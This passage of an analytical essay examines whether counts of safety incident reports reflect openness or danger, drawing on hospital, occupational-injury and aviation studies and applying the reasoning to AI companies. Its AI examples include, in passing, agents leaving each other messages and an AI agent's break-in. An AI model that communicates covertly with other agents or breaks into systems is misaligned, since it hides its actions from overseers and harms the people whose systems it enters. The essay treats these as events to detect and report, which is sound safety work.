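For the events in the last row, administrators suspected that staff were short of time or assumed a colleague would file the report. The table doesn't list fear of punishment, but that may be because frightened nurses wouldn't admit it to an administrator. If the administrators are even roughly right, though, most of the unreported events went unreported because staff didn't think there was anything to report. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, and fear of punishment seems unlikely to explain that difference.

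This weakens the case for treating the reporting rate as a measure of openness. If staff had also reported every event of the kinds they usually report, the capture fraction would have risen from 14% to 38%. The remaining gap depends on what staff think counts as a reportable event. The figures are imperfect because the investigators asked for the reports about two years after the events, and some hospitals may have failed to find or hand over a report. Still, only very poor records could have reduced a high capture fraction to 14%.

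A 2025 follow-up, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, found that hospitals missed 49% of harm events, down from 86% in the earlier study. TechTarget describes the fall as an improvement, but the later figure counts an event as captured if any of the hospital's monitoring systems picked it up, while the earlier one covers incident reports alone. Of the 94 events captured in the later study, reviews of medical records flagged 54% and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, so staff may not have become any more willing to report. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture severe events than temporary harm, which weakens the severity check.

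Reports to outside authorities miss even more events than hospitals' internal reports do. In a separate study of reports to state authorities, the HHS Office of Inspector General estimated that 12% of harm events met a state's reporting requirements, but that hospitals reported only 1% of harm events. Most of the events that hospitals should have reported but didn't were also missing from their own reporting systems. An AI company's public list has the same weakness, since the company can disclose only what someone inside or outside it has found.

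### The case against reading the count at all

Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian doctor and patient safety researcher, gives an even lower figure in PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). He estimates that incident reporting picks up about 5% of the events it should, and says that the data are useless in aggregate. At that rate, a small change in reporting habits can change the count a lot. If staff go from reporting 5 events in a hundred to reporting 7, the count rises by 40% although patients are as safe as before. Hospitals usually can't check whether this has happened, because they don't know how many events there were or how many times one could have happened.

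A new form can increase reporting even more. *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors* describes an emergency department that designed its own reporting tool. Its doctors reported 81 incidents in 2009 and 561 in 2012. The researchers believe that the department's safety culture also improved. It may have, but the sevenfold rise in reports doesn't establish that.

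A falling count is also hard to interpret. Carl Macrae, a psychologist who studies safety, argues in *The problem with incident reporting* (2015) that people may file fewer reports because they have got used to a problem, grown tired of reporting it or stopped noticing it. Managers can't distinguish this from real improvement by the count alone. At OpenAI, fear could also explain a fall, since three safety researchers whom the company fired in October 2026 said the dismissals had chilled open disagreement, although OpenAI denies that it fired them for speaking out (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

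Both critics also think that a high count can do harm. In most hospitals where Shojania has worked, staff report falls more than anything else. He thinks reporting them is almost pointless, because falls are common and their causes are well known, so a hospital would learn more from a short checklist of risk factors. Incident reports are meant for rare and alarming events, such as an operation on the wrong leg, which need an investigation within a day or two, while people still remember what happened. But Shojania's interviewer works at a hospital that receives 15,000 reports a year, and many hospitals have one person to read them. Macrae notes that airline investigators worry about over-reporting for this reason. An AI company that receives five hundred reports of agents retrying a failed command could easily miss one report of agents leaving each other messages.

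More fundamentally, Macrae argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of the aviation system. Airlines investigate reports and fix the problems they find, while hospitals, he says, mostly collect reports, categorise them and draw charts. When staff keep reporting the same problem, their organisation has a strong reporting culture but a poor learning culture. The inspector general's sample partly supports him, since hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff reported and changed a policy because of 5. Shojania says that increasing the number of reports is relatively easy and that fixing the problems is hard. Macrae adds that organisations may start to game the figures once they are judged on the number of reports.

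### A bad measure of danger may be a fair measure of willingness

These arguments are strong against using reports to count accidents but weaker against using them to study culture, as both critics partly concede. Macrae writes that incident data reveal more about trends in reporting behaviour than about safety, and reporting behaviour is what a researcher studying openness wants to observe. He even sees value in the bias, writing that "what makes for horrible statistics can make for wonderful learning," because attention to a problem leads people to notice and report more of it.

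An interviewer asked Shojania what he would conclude about a hospital whose reports had risen 30% in a year. He replied that he certainly wouldn't think it had become less safe, and that a higher rate is probably a good sign of engagement and culture. He expects reporting to fall again if managers don't act, because people stop filing reports that nobody answers. His view on this point is much closer to Edmondson's than to the restaurant inspector's.

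His answer is reasonable for a hospital, where roughly the same kinds of patients arrive each year and a sudden 30% rise in danger would be strange. It doesn't apply well to a company whose agents gain new abilities every few months, where a 30% or even 300% rise in dangerous events would be unremarkable. The inspector general's findings add another difficulty, because a low rate may mean that staff don't know what to report, rather than that they are unwilling to report it.

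Narrower counts might help with both problems. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a published reply to Macrae, agrees that simply seeking more reports is a mistake but suggests that targeted reporting could be useful. An AI company could, for instance, tell its evaluation staff to report every skipped test and compare their reports with the release records. The company would then know how many tests staff skipped, and the share they reported would give some indication of their candour.

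### Where the three views disagree

The disagreement between people who welcome a high reporting rate, people who fear it and people who ignore it comes down to six questions:

1. **Do organisations differ more in what goes wrong or in how much of it people report?** Edmondson's explanation of her hospital results needs the differences in reporting to be larger. The exposure argument needs the opposite. Macrae doubts that anyone can find out from the reports themselves.
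2. **Does a good culture prevent events as well as reveal them?** If it prevents a great many, the best companies could end up with low rates, and a high rate would be a bad sign after all.
3. **Why do people stay silent?** Fear, lack of time and a narrow idea of what counts all lower the rate, but only fear is what psychological safety is supposed to remove.
4. **Do serious events reach the count whatever the culture?** If they do, the mix of severity can separate danger from candour. The hospital evidence suggests that they often don't.
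5. **Did the way of counting stay the same?** A new form, a new monitor or a new rule about disclosure can change the number more than culture does.
6. **Can anyone count the events independently?** With a good independent count, a researcher could calculate the capture fraction and much of the dispute would disappear. Hospitals have patients' charts for this purpose, and AI companies have their agents' logs.

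## When a better culture raises the count and when it lowers it

Arithmetic can settle part of this dispute, because each of the three views is right about some companies and wrong about others. Before a company can count a safety problem, the problem has to happen and someone has to notice it. That person has to be willing to report it, and the report has to reach a channel where somebody counts it. So the number of reports is

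R = N × d × w × c

- R is the number of safety reports in a period.
- N is the number of reportable events.
- d is the share of those events that someone notices and recognises as a problem.
- w is the share of noticed events that someone is willing to report.
- c is the share of those that enter a counted channel.

The capture fraction is d × w × c.

### From an event to a counted report

Suppose staff at an AI company skip 100 required tests in a year. Their colleagues notice 50 of the skipped tests and are willing to report 25 of those. They report 20 to the compliance team and mention the other five only to people sitting nearby. Then d is 50%, w is 50% and c is 80%, so the capture fraction is 20% and the company counts 20 reports.

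Edmondson's explanation of her hospital results involves only N and w. The capture fraction also depends on how many events people notice and how much of what they pass on goes through a counted channel, so teams that differ in their willingness to report can still produce the same count. Suppose a frightened team and a relaxed team each have 100 reportable events. The frightened team notices half of them and is willing to report half of those. Its members don't trust one another enough to chat about problems, so 90% of what they pass on goes through the hotline, which makes about 22 reports. The relaxed team notices 80% and is willing to report 90% of those, but it sorts out most problems by talking, so only 30% reach a counted channel, which also makes about 22 reports.

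Because the factors multiply, one small factor is enough to keep the count low. If staff notice only 10% of what a company's agents do wrong, the capture fraction can't exceed 10%, even if staff are completely honest.

Researchers who study workplace injuries have long used a similar breakdown. *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance* (Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman, 2002) describes a series of "filters" between an injury and the official statistics, with examples of cases lost at each one. Doctors had asked only two of 14 Massachusetts patients with work-related asthma about their jobs, and had not connected any of the 14 patients' symptoms with work, so those cases went unrecognised. At several industrial plants, more than 85% of 98 employees had a work-related illness or injury, but fewer than 5% had officially reported one. Their reasons for not reporting included fear of being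 disciplined or seen as complainers. At a baseball cap factory, managers reduced the number of injuries in the log by adding new injuries to old reports.

People who don't report also give mixed reasons. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 872 nurses at an infectious disease hospital in China about needle injuries and other accidental contact with patients' blood or body fluids. The nurses recalled 747 exposures in the past year and said they had formally reported 374, a capture fraction of 50%. Among nurses who had left at least one exposure unreported, 45% said fear of blame was very much or extremely a reason, 38% said the same about a long or complicated process, and 29% about not knowing that they should report. When the nurses had to choose one main reason, the process came first with 14%, just ahead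 of fear of blame and not knowing how or where to report. Even if the hospital removed all fear, it would probably still miss many exposures.

### The condition for a rising count

Write k for the capture fraction, and suppose a company's culture improves. The number of events goes from N₁ to N₂ and the capture fraction from k₁ to k₂. The count rises if N₂ × k₂ is larger than N₁ × k₁, which is the same as

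k₂ ÷ k₁ > N₁ ÷ N₂

The count rises only if the capture fraction grows by a larger factor than the number of events shrinks. If a better culture halves the number of events, the capture fraction has to more than double for the count to rise.

Raising the count through better reporting gets harder as the culture improves, because the share of events that staff report can't exceed 100%. If staff already report 90% of events, better reporting can raise the count by only about 11%, so a fall of more than 10% in the number of events would lower the count even if staff reported every remaining event.

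If a better culture keeps reducing the number of events, the number of reports must eventually fall. It would typically rise first, as staff become less afraid to report, and then fall as they have less to report. This pattern depends on the order in which things improve. If a company fixes its technical controls before its staff trust management, the count could fall from the start. If some events happen however good the culture is, the count will level off above zero.

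The relative size of the two effects determines whether a real organisation is on the rising or the falling part. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms* gives some evidence on the capture fraction. It cites a study by Probst and colleagues in which workers left 81% of eligible injuries unreported at organisations with a poor safety climate and 47% at organisations with a positive one. The capture fraction was therefore 19% in the first group and 53%, or 2.8 times as high, in the second. At that ratio, the organisations with the better climate would receive more reports per worker unless they had at least 64% fewer injuries.

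The effect was smaller among the Chinese nurses. Tang and colleagues found that nurses who rated their hospital's safety climate one standard deviation higher had about 24% fewer unreported exposures, after allowing for the number of exposures each nurse had. One standard deviation is roughly the distance from an average nurse to one in the top sixth. If the safety climate improved by that much across the whole hospital and the nurses' reporting changed to match, the capture fraction would go from 50% to about 62%, and reports would rise unless exposures fell by more than about 19%.

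Exposures might well fall by about that much. Nurses who had been exposed rated the climate 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.4 for the others. A better climate may prevent injuries, or a needlestick injury may lower a nurse's opinion of her hospital. Also, two of the six climate questions were about blame and the response to incident reports, so part of the link between climate and reporting may come from the wording of the questions. But if these figures are roughly right, the fall in exposures could almost cancel out the rise in the share reported, and a real improvement in culture would hardly change the number of reports.

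### Four invented companies

The companies in this table are made up. They have the same number of staff and run the same number of agents, so dividing by either wouldn't change the comparison.

| Invented company | Reportable events | Capture fraction | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Birch | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Cedar | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Elm | 5,000 | 5% | 250 |

If Ash improved until it resembled Birch, its capture fraction would grow eightfold and its events would fall by less than half, so its reports would nearly quintuple. People who welcome a rising count would be right in this case. If Birch then improved until it resembled Cedar, its capture fraction would grow by a factor of 2.25, but its events would fall to a third, so its reports would fall by a quarter. Anyone who took that fall as good news, as Vogus and Sutcliffe did with medication errors, would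 also be right.

Elm's staff are as unlikely to report an event as Ash's, but Elm has five times as many events, perhaps because it gives its agents more access to the internet. Exposure explains the whole difference between the two companies' report counts.

Comparing Birch with Elm by report count is misleading. Birch received 240 reports and Elm received 250, but Elm had more than eight times as many events. At Birch, 360 events went unreported, compared with 4,750 at Elm. Ranking the four companies by number of reports would put Elm first, although it is the most dangerous.

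Capture fractions can be as low as 5% or as high as 90%. Tang and colleagues cite a study of 360 Chinese hospitals in which workers notified their institution of only 4.6% of injuries. *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (Stoner, Economou and Drummond, 2018) cites estimates that Brazil's surveillance system detected between 84% and 91% of tuberculosis cases each year from 2012 to 2014. Tuberculosis is serious and notification is mandatory, so most companies will probably capture a smaller share of near misses.

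Collecting more years of reports wouldn't distinguish Birch from Elm. Stoner and colleagues treat the recorded count as a random number whose average is the true average number of cases multiplied by the probability that each case is reported. Ten more years of data would give a more precise estimate of each company's average, which is about 250 reports a year, but a researcher still couldn't work out the true number of cases or the probability of reporting from it.

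To separate the true number of events from the share reported, the researcher needs information from outside the reports. This could be a set of cases where the record is known to be complete, or an independent estimate of the average share reported. At an AI company, that estimate might come from comparing reports with the agents' logs. *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021) calls the separation extremely challenging without contextual information, such as variables related to under-reporting and variables related to the true number of events.

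Safety culture is an awkward variable here because it probably affects both how many events occur and how often people report them. Stoner and colleagues assume that different variables affect events and reporting, and they warn that their model alone cannot determine which group a variable belongs to. So adding a culture score to the model would not be enough to show whether the score is associated with more open reporting or with more events.

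### What zero reports can mean

A count of zero, which Anthropic has reported, may mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported what did. How strongly it suggests underreporting depends mainly on how many events one would expect at such a company.

If events occur independently of one another, and each has the same chance of becoming a counted report, the Poisson formula gives the probability of receiving no reports at all:

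probability of zero = e^(−k × N)

Here k is again the capture fraction, N is now the expected number of events, and e is about 2.718. Suppose a company should expect 5 reportable events in a year. If it captures 10% of them, the expected number of reports is 0.5, and the probability of receiving none is 0.61. If it captures 90%, the expected number rises to 4.5, and the probability of receiving none falls to 0.011.

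| Events expected | Probability of zero at 10% capture | Probability of zero at 90% capture | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.011 | about 55 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.64 | about 1.5 to 1 |

The ratio measures how strongly a silent year favors low capture. Suppose someone starts out thinking that 10% and 90% capture are equally likely. After a silent year with 5 expected events, they should be about 98% confident that the company captures only 10%. Even someone who started out thinking high capture was ten times as likely should now put about 85% on low capture. With half an event expected, the person who started undecided should only move to about 60%. A silent year at a small team with little to report is therefore almost no evidence of low capture.

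The ratio of 55 to 1 assumes that incidents are independent, though, and AI incidents often aren't. One badly behaved model can cause dozens in a week, and its replacement may cause none. This clustering makes a year with no reports more likely, even if staff report nearly everything. Stoner and colleagues also give a version of their model for clustered events, which replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial. With fairly strong clustering (a dispersion parameter of 1), the probability of zero reports is 0.67 at 10% capture and 0.18 at 90%, so the ratio drops to less than 4 to 1.

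It is also hard to know how many events to expect. Tang and colleagues cite a review in which official registries gave between 43 and 203 injuries from needles and other sharps per thousand health workers a year, while questionnaires gave between 1,800 and 7,000. If the questionnaires are closer to the truth, an expected number taken from a registry would be about nine times too low or worse, and anyone using it might accept a suspiciously low number of reports as normal.

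The calculation also assumes the same 5 events at both kinds of company, although a good culture may have prevented some of them. Suppose a company with a poor culture expects 10 events and receives reports of 10% of them, while one with a good culture expects a single event and has a 90% chance of receiving a report if it occurs. The probability of zero reports is then 0.37 at the first and 0.41 at the second, so a lack of reports is slight evidence of a good culture.

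A count of zero reports is therefore a bad sign only if even a careful company would have had several events. A large AI developer probably would, because its agents run all day and its staff work to launch dates. If late or skipped tests count as reportable events, a whole year without any would be surprising.

### Other figures that can break a tie

Someone who can't count the events at Birch and Elm might still tell the two companies apart with more detail about the reports themselves.

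The ratio of near misses to harms is probably the most useful detail. People can easily ignore a near miss, but harm tends to leave evidence and upset somebody. If so, a company with a low capture fraction should fail to record most of its near misses but record a larger share of its harms. Webb and colleagues, whose filter model Azaroff and colleagues adapted, made the same point about injuries, writing that unless the filters let every injury through, those that remain at each step will be "fewer and more severe".

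Suppose that at both Birch and Elm there are really 24 near misses for every harm. Birch's 600 events are then 576 near misses and 24 harms, and Elm's 5,000 are 4,800 near misses and 200 harms. The reports might divide like this:

| Invented company | Near misses reported | Harms reported | Near misses per harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 222 of 576 | 18 of 24 | 12 |
| Elm | 150 of 4,800 | 100 of 200 | 1.5 |

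The totals are almost equal but the ratios are very different, and Elm's ratio should worry its managers.

The ratio of near misses to harms can mislead if two companies do different work. A team that tests agents in a sealed environment will have many near misses and almost no harms, while a team that runs agents on customers' systems may have more harms no matter how candidly it reports. Managers can also raise the ratio by asking everyone to file two near misses a month, but many of those reports will probably be trivial. The ratio is also unstable at a company with very few harms, because one more incident can cut it in half.

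The mix of minor and serious reports can mislead because people also leave serious events unreported, as staff at American hospitals did. Of the Chinese nurses whose latest exposure involved a patient known to carry HIV or hepatitis B or C, 54% had reported all their exposures that year, compared with 37% of the other exposed nurses. The greater danger seems to have made some difference, but nearly half of the nurses who faced it had still left at least one exposure unreported.

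Azaroff and colleagues describe a similar pattern among cleaners and other service workers in Baltimore hospitals. Of 108 workers injured in the previous year, 42 had failed to report at least one injury. A common reason was that the injury was too minor, but in 64% of the answers about unreported injuries, workers said the injury had needed medical care.

A high share of serious reports can even be a good sign. If a company has fixed most of its small problems, a larger share of the remaining ones may be serious, even when staff report nearly all of them. The share also depends on who grades the reports. For example, a manager with a launch next week may rate an AI agent's break-in as moderate when an engineer would rate it as critical.

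The share of reports that are anonymous might show how afraid employees are. Gregory Keating of the employment law firm Littler links the rise in anonymous reporting to job insecurity and fear of retaliation, and the firm cites hotline data in which about 52% of US reports were anonymous. If Elm's reports were mostly anonymous and Birch's mostly signed, Keating's explanation would fit what is known about the two companies.

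But the anonymous share leaves out people who were too frightened to report at all. A company with no anonymous route has an anonymous share of zero, which may be the worst case. Suppose it receives 20 signed reports a year, then adds an anonymous form and gets 20 more. The share rises from zero to 50% although nobody has become more afraid, and the company now receives twice as many reports. This is realistic, since 59% of the nurses who had left exposures unreported said an anonymous or confidential option would help.

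Some of the growth in anonymous reporting may also come from technology and have little to do with fear. Safecall (2026), a company that runs whistleblowing services, finds that 56% of its cases are anonymous and that 71% of all reports now arrive through the web. Leaving a name off a web form is easier than withholding it from a person on the telephone.

Finally, a company can count how many people report more than once. Someone who files a second report has seen what happened after the first and presumably thought it was worth reporting again. In the Chinese hospital, 24% of the nurses who had left exposures unreported said an unhelpful response to an earlier report was "very much" or "extremely" a reason, and 55% said feedback on the outcome would make them more likely to report. If many people at a company report once and never again, its managers should find out how the company handled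 those first reports.

Repeat reports can also come from a company that never fixes anything, where the same engineer reports the same broken access control every month, so it helps to check whether later reports concern new problems. The number of people reporting also matters, because 240 reports from 150 people suggest a much more open company than 240 reports from six. At a safe company, many people will report only once because they never come across a second problem. A company also often can't tell whether two anonymous reports came from the same person, so the more anonymity it offers, the less it will know about who reports again.

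## What data from hospitals, airlines and companies show

England's hospitals offer a fairly good test of the prediction that a healthier culture produces more reports. Since 2003 they have sent reports of patient safety incidents to a national database, and the National Health Service (NHS) separately surveys their staff about working conditions. Researchers can therefore compare a hospital's reporting rate with ratings of its culture that don't come from the reports.

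### English hospitals

Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, compared reporting rates with other safety and quality data for all of England's acute hospitals, using 18 months of reports. Hospitals with higher reporting rates had better survey results on safety culture and better risk-management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, so these hospitals seemed to be adding reports of other problems. This is encouraging because Shojania's complaint about incident reporting was that hospitals learn almost nothing from reports of falls.

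Rates also rose steadily after a hospital joined the database. Some of that rise probably came from practice with the system and had little to do with culture.

Howell and colleagues later used the same database to study reporting in 2011, when acute hospitals filed about 400,000 reports. The typical trust, an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals, filed 5.87 reports per hundred admissions. Howell and colleagues compared each trust's rate with its staff's answers to nine survey questions. A typical trust had about 400 respondents.

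| What staff said | Correlation with the trust's reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| The trust tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 |
| The trust treats reports confidentially | 0.17 |
| The trust acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 (not significant) |
| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 (not significant) |
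| The trust treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 (not significant) |
| The trust punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

Every correlation between the reporting rate and a rating of the trust is in the direction Edmondson would expect, but all of them are small. Even with the strongest, 0.26, the reporting rate is a poor guide to any one trust. If two trusts were picked at random, the one with the higher reporting rate would also score better on encouraging reports about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

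The questions about seeing and reporting incidents bear most directly on whether willingness to report or danger affects the reporting rate more. If danger mattered more, trusts where more staff had seen incidents should have had higher rates. The rate correlated more strongly with the share of staff who had reported an incident (0.18) than with the share who had seen one (0.09). This favours willingness, but only slightly, because the difference could be chance.

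Reason's theory of a just culture implies that both punishment and fair treatment should matter, but only the answers about punishment had a significant correlation with reporting. The two questions are close to opposites, so the difference between them is probably noise, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single row.

Neither Hutchinson and colleagues nor Howell and colleagues found a link between reporting rates and death rates. In the 2011 data the correlation was −0.01. Death rates are a poor test of whether more reports mean more danger (which would predict a positive correlation) or a better safety culture (which would predict a negative one). Most patients who die in hospital do not die because of an error, and Howell and colleagues mention research in which a hospital's death rate was only weakly related to the proportion of deaths that were avoidable. Patients' ratings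 of their care also had no significant link with reporting.

The paper also states, including in its conclusion, that trusts with more reports faced significantly fewer legal claims, but its tables don't support this. The correlation between claims per bed and the reporting rate was −0.15, with a 12% probability of a result at least that strong by chance, and the link was weaker after allowing for other features of the trusts. The data on legal claims therefore give little support for reading reports as a sign of good culture.

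The result for reports of actual harm, which made up 28% of the total, was significant and in the opposite direction. Trusts with more legal claims per bed had more of these reports. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may write up a harmful event when they expect the patient to sue. A simpler explanation is that more patients were harmed. Trusts with more doctors per bed had fewer reports of harm, which is also what one would expect if these reports partly track how much harm occurs. The total number of reports, by contrast, was related to what staff said about openness.

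Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety, although the regulator was already looking at them. Their conclusion seems right. They cite a study in which the national database contained only 5% of the errors that harmed patients. Reporting rates in the middle half of trusts spanned a range of about two reports per hundred admissions, and when staff report so few events, a small difference in reporting habits could explain that range.

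### What staff say about reporting

Many studies of culture and reporting use only a questionnaire. The most common one in hospitals asks staff to rate parts of their workplace culture, such as teamwork. It also asks how often various kinds of mistakes get reported and how many reports the respondent has filed in the past year.

El-Jardali, Dimassi and colleagues (2011), in *Predictors and outcomes of patient safety culture in hospitals*, gave this questionnaire to 12,250 staff at 68 Lebanese hospitals, and 6,807 replied. Staff who said they heard back about errors also tended to say that mistakes usually get reported. The correlation was 0.38, stronger than for any other part of safety culture in the study.

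The link with the number of reports respondents had filed themselves was much weaker. El-Jardali and colleagues sorted respondents into those who had filed no reports, one to five, or more than five. After they allowed for the other ratings, each extra point for feedback on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of being in a higher group by 1.17. About 43% of nurses had filed at least one report, and that increase in the odds would raise the figure to about 47%. The odds ratio for openness of communication, which is closer to psychological safety, was 1.03, indistinguishable from no effect.

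The two questions produce different answers partly because they measure different things. When staff answer "How often do mistakes get reported?", they estimate something like the capture fraction. The number of reports a person has filed also depends on how many mistakes she has come across. If a better culture leads to fewer mistakes in her unit, she may truthfully say that people report nearly every mistake while filing fewer reports herself.

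The results for handoffs, when one shift or unit passes a patient to another, fit this explanation. A one-point better handoff rating was associated with 21% lower odds of filing more reports. Nurses on units with good handoffs probably have fewer lost instructions and missed doses to report, and are unlikely to be more secretive than other nurses.

Reporting also varies by job. Among quality and safety staff, 30% had filed more than five reports, compared with 6% of nurses. Yet the quality and safety staff gave the lowest estimate of how often mistakes get reported. They see more reports than anyone else, and presumably more unreported mistakes, so their low estimate makes the higher estimates from other hospital staff look doubtful.

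Mood may also inflate the correlation of 0.38. Respondents who like their hospital will tend to rate both feedback and reporting favourably. El-Jardali and colleagues discuss this problem and took some precautions, such as making the survey anonymous, but anonymity doesn't prevent mood from affecting the answers. Mood is less likely to change how many reports a respondent remembers filing.

A far larger American analysis has the same weakness. Jonathan Burlison, James Hoffman and their colleagues analysed answers from 223,412 staff at 967 hospitals, as St. Jude Children's Research Hospital describes in *Patient safety benefits when hospitals provide feedback to staff who report errors* (2016). Of ten aspects of culture, feedback about errors had the strongest link with reporting, whether or not the error could have harmed anyone. But the analysis measured how likely staff thought it was that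 an event would be reported, and nobody compared their answers with the reports the hospitals received. A later survey, *Assessing Patient Safety Culture in United States Hospitals*, also found that staff who rated the culture highly thought events were reported more often.

Surveys have produced conflicting results on whether staff who file more reports rate their hospital's safety culture more highly. In *Patient safety culture in Iranian teaching hospitals*, staff who had filed more reports rated every part of the culture more highly. Those with no reports gave teamwork in their unit an average of 3.16 out of 5, and those with more than five gave it 3.60. In 2026, *Patient Safety Culture and Its Work-Related Predictors Among Hemodialysis Nurses in Jeddah* found something close to the reverse among nurses in Saudi Arabia. Nurses who had filed no reports in a year and those who had filed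 6 to 20 each had more than four times the odds of rating the culture well, compared with nurses who had filed more than 21.

These results may be compatible. A nurse who files two reports a year may do so because she trusts her manager, while one who files two a month probably works somewhere with serious problems and gives it a low rating. But the Saudi results are barely statistically significant, so they may not replicate.

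A survey can also miss a reporting system that has stopped working altogether. *Nurses' Perception of Patient Safety Culture in a Referral Hospital* combined the questionnaire with a search for adverse events related to nursing care on the adult wards of a hospital in Valencia. The researchers identified 214 events, but the official registry contained none of them and so would have suggested a perfect record.

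### Medication errors and good nursing practice

The strongest evidence against the prediction comes from studies of medication errors. In *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses on 78 units of ten American Catholic hospitals, then counted the medication errors that staff reported over the next six months, about 12 per unit.

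Their main measure was "safety organizing", meaning how much nurses do things like discuss errors and question the usual way of working. After allowing for size, type and staffing, a unit one standard deviation above average on safety organizing had about 11% fewer reported errors.

Vogus and Sutcliffe also measured trust by asking nurses whether their manager was fair and acted with integrity. This time the relationship was reversed, and a unit one standard deviation above average on trust had about 16% more reported errors. The result resembles Edmondson's finding that units with well-regarded nurse managers had higher error rates, although people usually cite Vogus and Sutcliffe's study against her.

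The two factors also interact. Where nurses did little safety organizing, higher trust was associated with about 38% more reported errors per standard deviation of trust. Where they did a lot, it was associated with about 4% fewer. (Both figures are calculated from the paper's coefficients.) Vogus and Sutcliffe conclude that a trusted manager makes safety organizing more effective. It is also possible that trust makes nurses more willing to report, which raises the count only on units with many errors left to report.

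Vogus and Sutcliffe acknowledge the intuitive appeal of expecting more reports from a good safety culture, but write that "the preponderance of empirical studies show the opposite." They base this on four papers, of which one is their own and two are by the same team. They also argue that if more reported errors were a sign of a good unit, units with more reported errors should do well on other measures, but nurse managers rated the quality of care lower on those units. This argument is less persuasive because the error reports themselves may have led managers to give lower ratings.

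*An Investigation of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Medication Errors* (Hofmann and Mark, 2006) found that hospital units with a better safety climate had fewer reported medication errors, fewer back injuries among nurses and fewer urinary infections among patients. Laboratory tests detect urinary infections whether or not a nurse files an incident report, so secrecy is unlikely to explain why both infections and reported errors were lower on these units.

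Staffing can affect whether a worse culture goes with more reported errors. Chang and Mark (2010), in *Effects of learning climate and registered nurse staffing on medication errors*, studied 279 nursing units and found more reported errors on units that had both a poor learning climate and a low proportion of registered nurses. A poor climate may lead to fewer errors on a unit with enough experienced staff to catch mistakes.

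The 2021 *Systematic review* of nurses' safety attitudes and patient outcomes covers six studies of medication errors, four of which linked better attitudes to fewer errors. Only two of the six used hospitals' incident data, and of those, only Hofmann and Mark's found the link. The others relied on nurses' own accounts of errors. In one of these, nurses who said they routinely reported every event also reported less frequent medication errors. A healthy safety culture should produce this pattern, but both measures were self-reported.

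Flynn and her co-authors (2012) asked 686 nurses on 82 units at 14 American hospitals about their working environment and how they intercept errors, for example by noticing a wrong dose before giving it. Nurses in more supportive environments did more to intercept errors, and fewer errors got past them.

Catching an error before it reaches a patient can raise or lower a hospital's error count, depending on whether the hospital counts such near misses. Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and a nurse notices. This adds a report if the hospital collects near-miss reports and she files one, but it keeps the error out of the count if the hospital counts only errors that reach a patient. Two hospitals with equally good nurses could therefore draw opposite conclusions about whether a good culture raises the number of reports.

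These findings fit poorly with Edmondson's explanation of her eight units. Her strongest correlation was among errors known only because someone chose to report them, and most of the errors in Vogus and Sutcliffe's data should be of that kind. If willingness to report usually affected the counts more than the actual number of errors did, their 78 units should have shown the same pattern clearly, but only the result for trust did. However, Vogus and Sutcliffe cite earlier research in which reporting systems captured only 5% to 15% of medication errors, and they warn against treating their counts as true error rates. A unit could look safer than it is because its nurses fix errors together without reporting them.

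### Changes over time

Comparing a hospital with its own past avoids some of these problems, since its building, specialties and rules stay roughly the same. English acute hospitals sent about 67,000 reports to the national database between 2003 and 2005, and over a million in 2013 alone. Hospitals did not become that much more dangerous, so most of the rise must have come from more hospitals joining and more staff using the system. The share of incidents that get reported can therefore change far more than the danger does.

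Koike, Ito and colleagues (2022), in *Change in the Number of Patient Safety Reports*, followed a single large Japanese hospital for 16 years and analysed 96,332 reports. The hospital had told staff that it would not blame them for incidents. It also trained them every year, gave them feedback and introduced an electronic form. The number of reports per worker rose, but not for every kind of incident at once:

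- Reports of near misses and harmless incidents rose first, and continued to rise.
- Reports of incidents that needed treatment rose significantly only in the last period, from about 2016.
- Reports of the gravest incidents, which caused permanent damage or death or required intensive care, did not rise significantly.

This is roughly the pattern one would expect if staff were becoming more candid. People admit to harmless mistakes first because they have little to lose, and they report embarrassing ones after they have seen what happens to colleagues who speak up. If the hospital had simply become more dangerous, reports of serious harm would probably have risen early too.

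But Koike and colleagues didn't measure culture separately. They used the number of reports per worker as their indicator of safety culture and inferred from the rise that the culture had matured, which assumes the point in dispute. The electronic form alone might explain much of the early rise, because people tend to avoid spending ten minutes writing up a harmless slip on paper. The delay in reporting more serious incidents is harder to explain that way.

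### Why fatal crashes can't settle it for airlines

Aviation has better reporting than medicine, and nobody can hide a fatal crash. At British Airways in the 1990s, the number of reports rose while the number of the most serious ones fell, but this was a single airline that graded its own risks. It would be more convincing to compare many airlines and see whether those with more reported incidents have more or fewer fatal crashes.

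Fatal crashes are so rare that a comparison among safe airlines is unlikely to detect a difference. Suppose five airlines with a good culture average one fatal crash per ten million flights, and five with a worse culture average two. Each airline makes half a million flights a year. Over ten years, the expected number of crashes is 2.5 for the good group and 5 for the other. There is about a 13% chance that the good group has more crashes and a 10% chance of a tie. A researcher would have only about a 7% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in the right direction.

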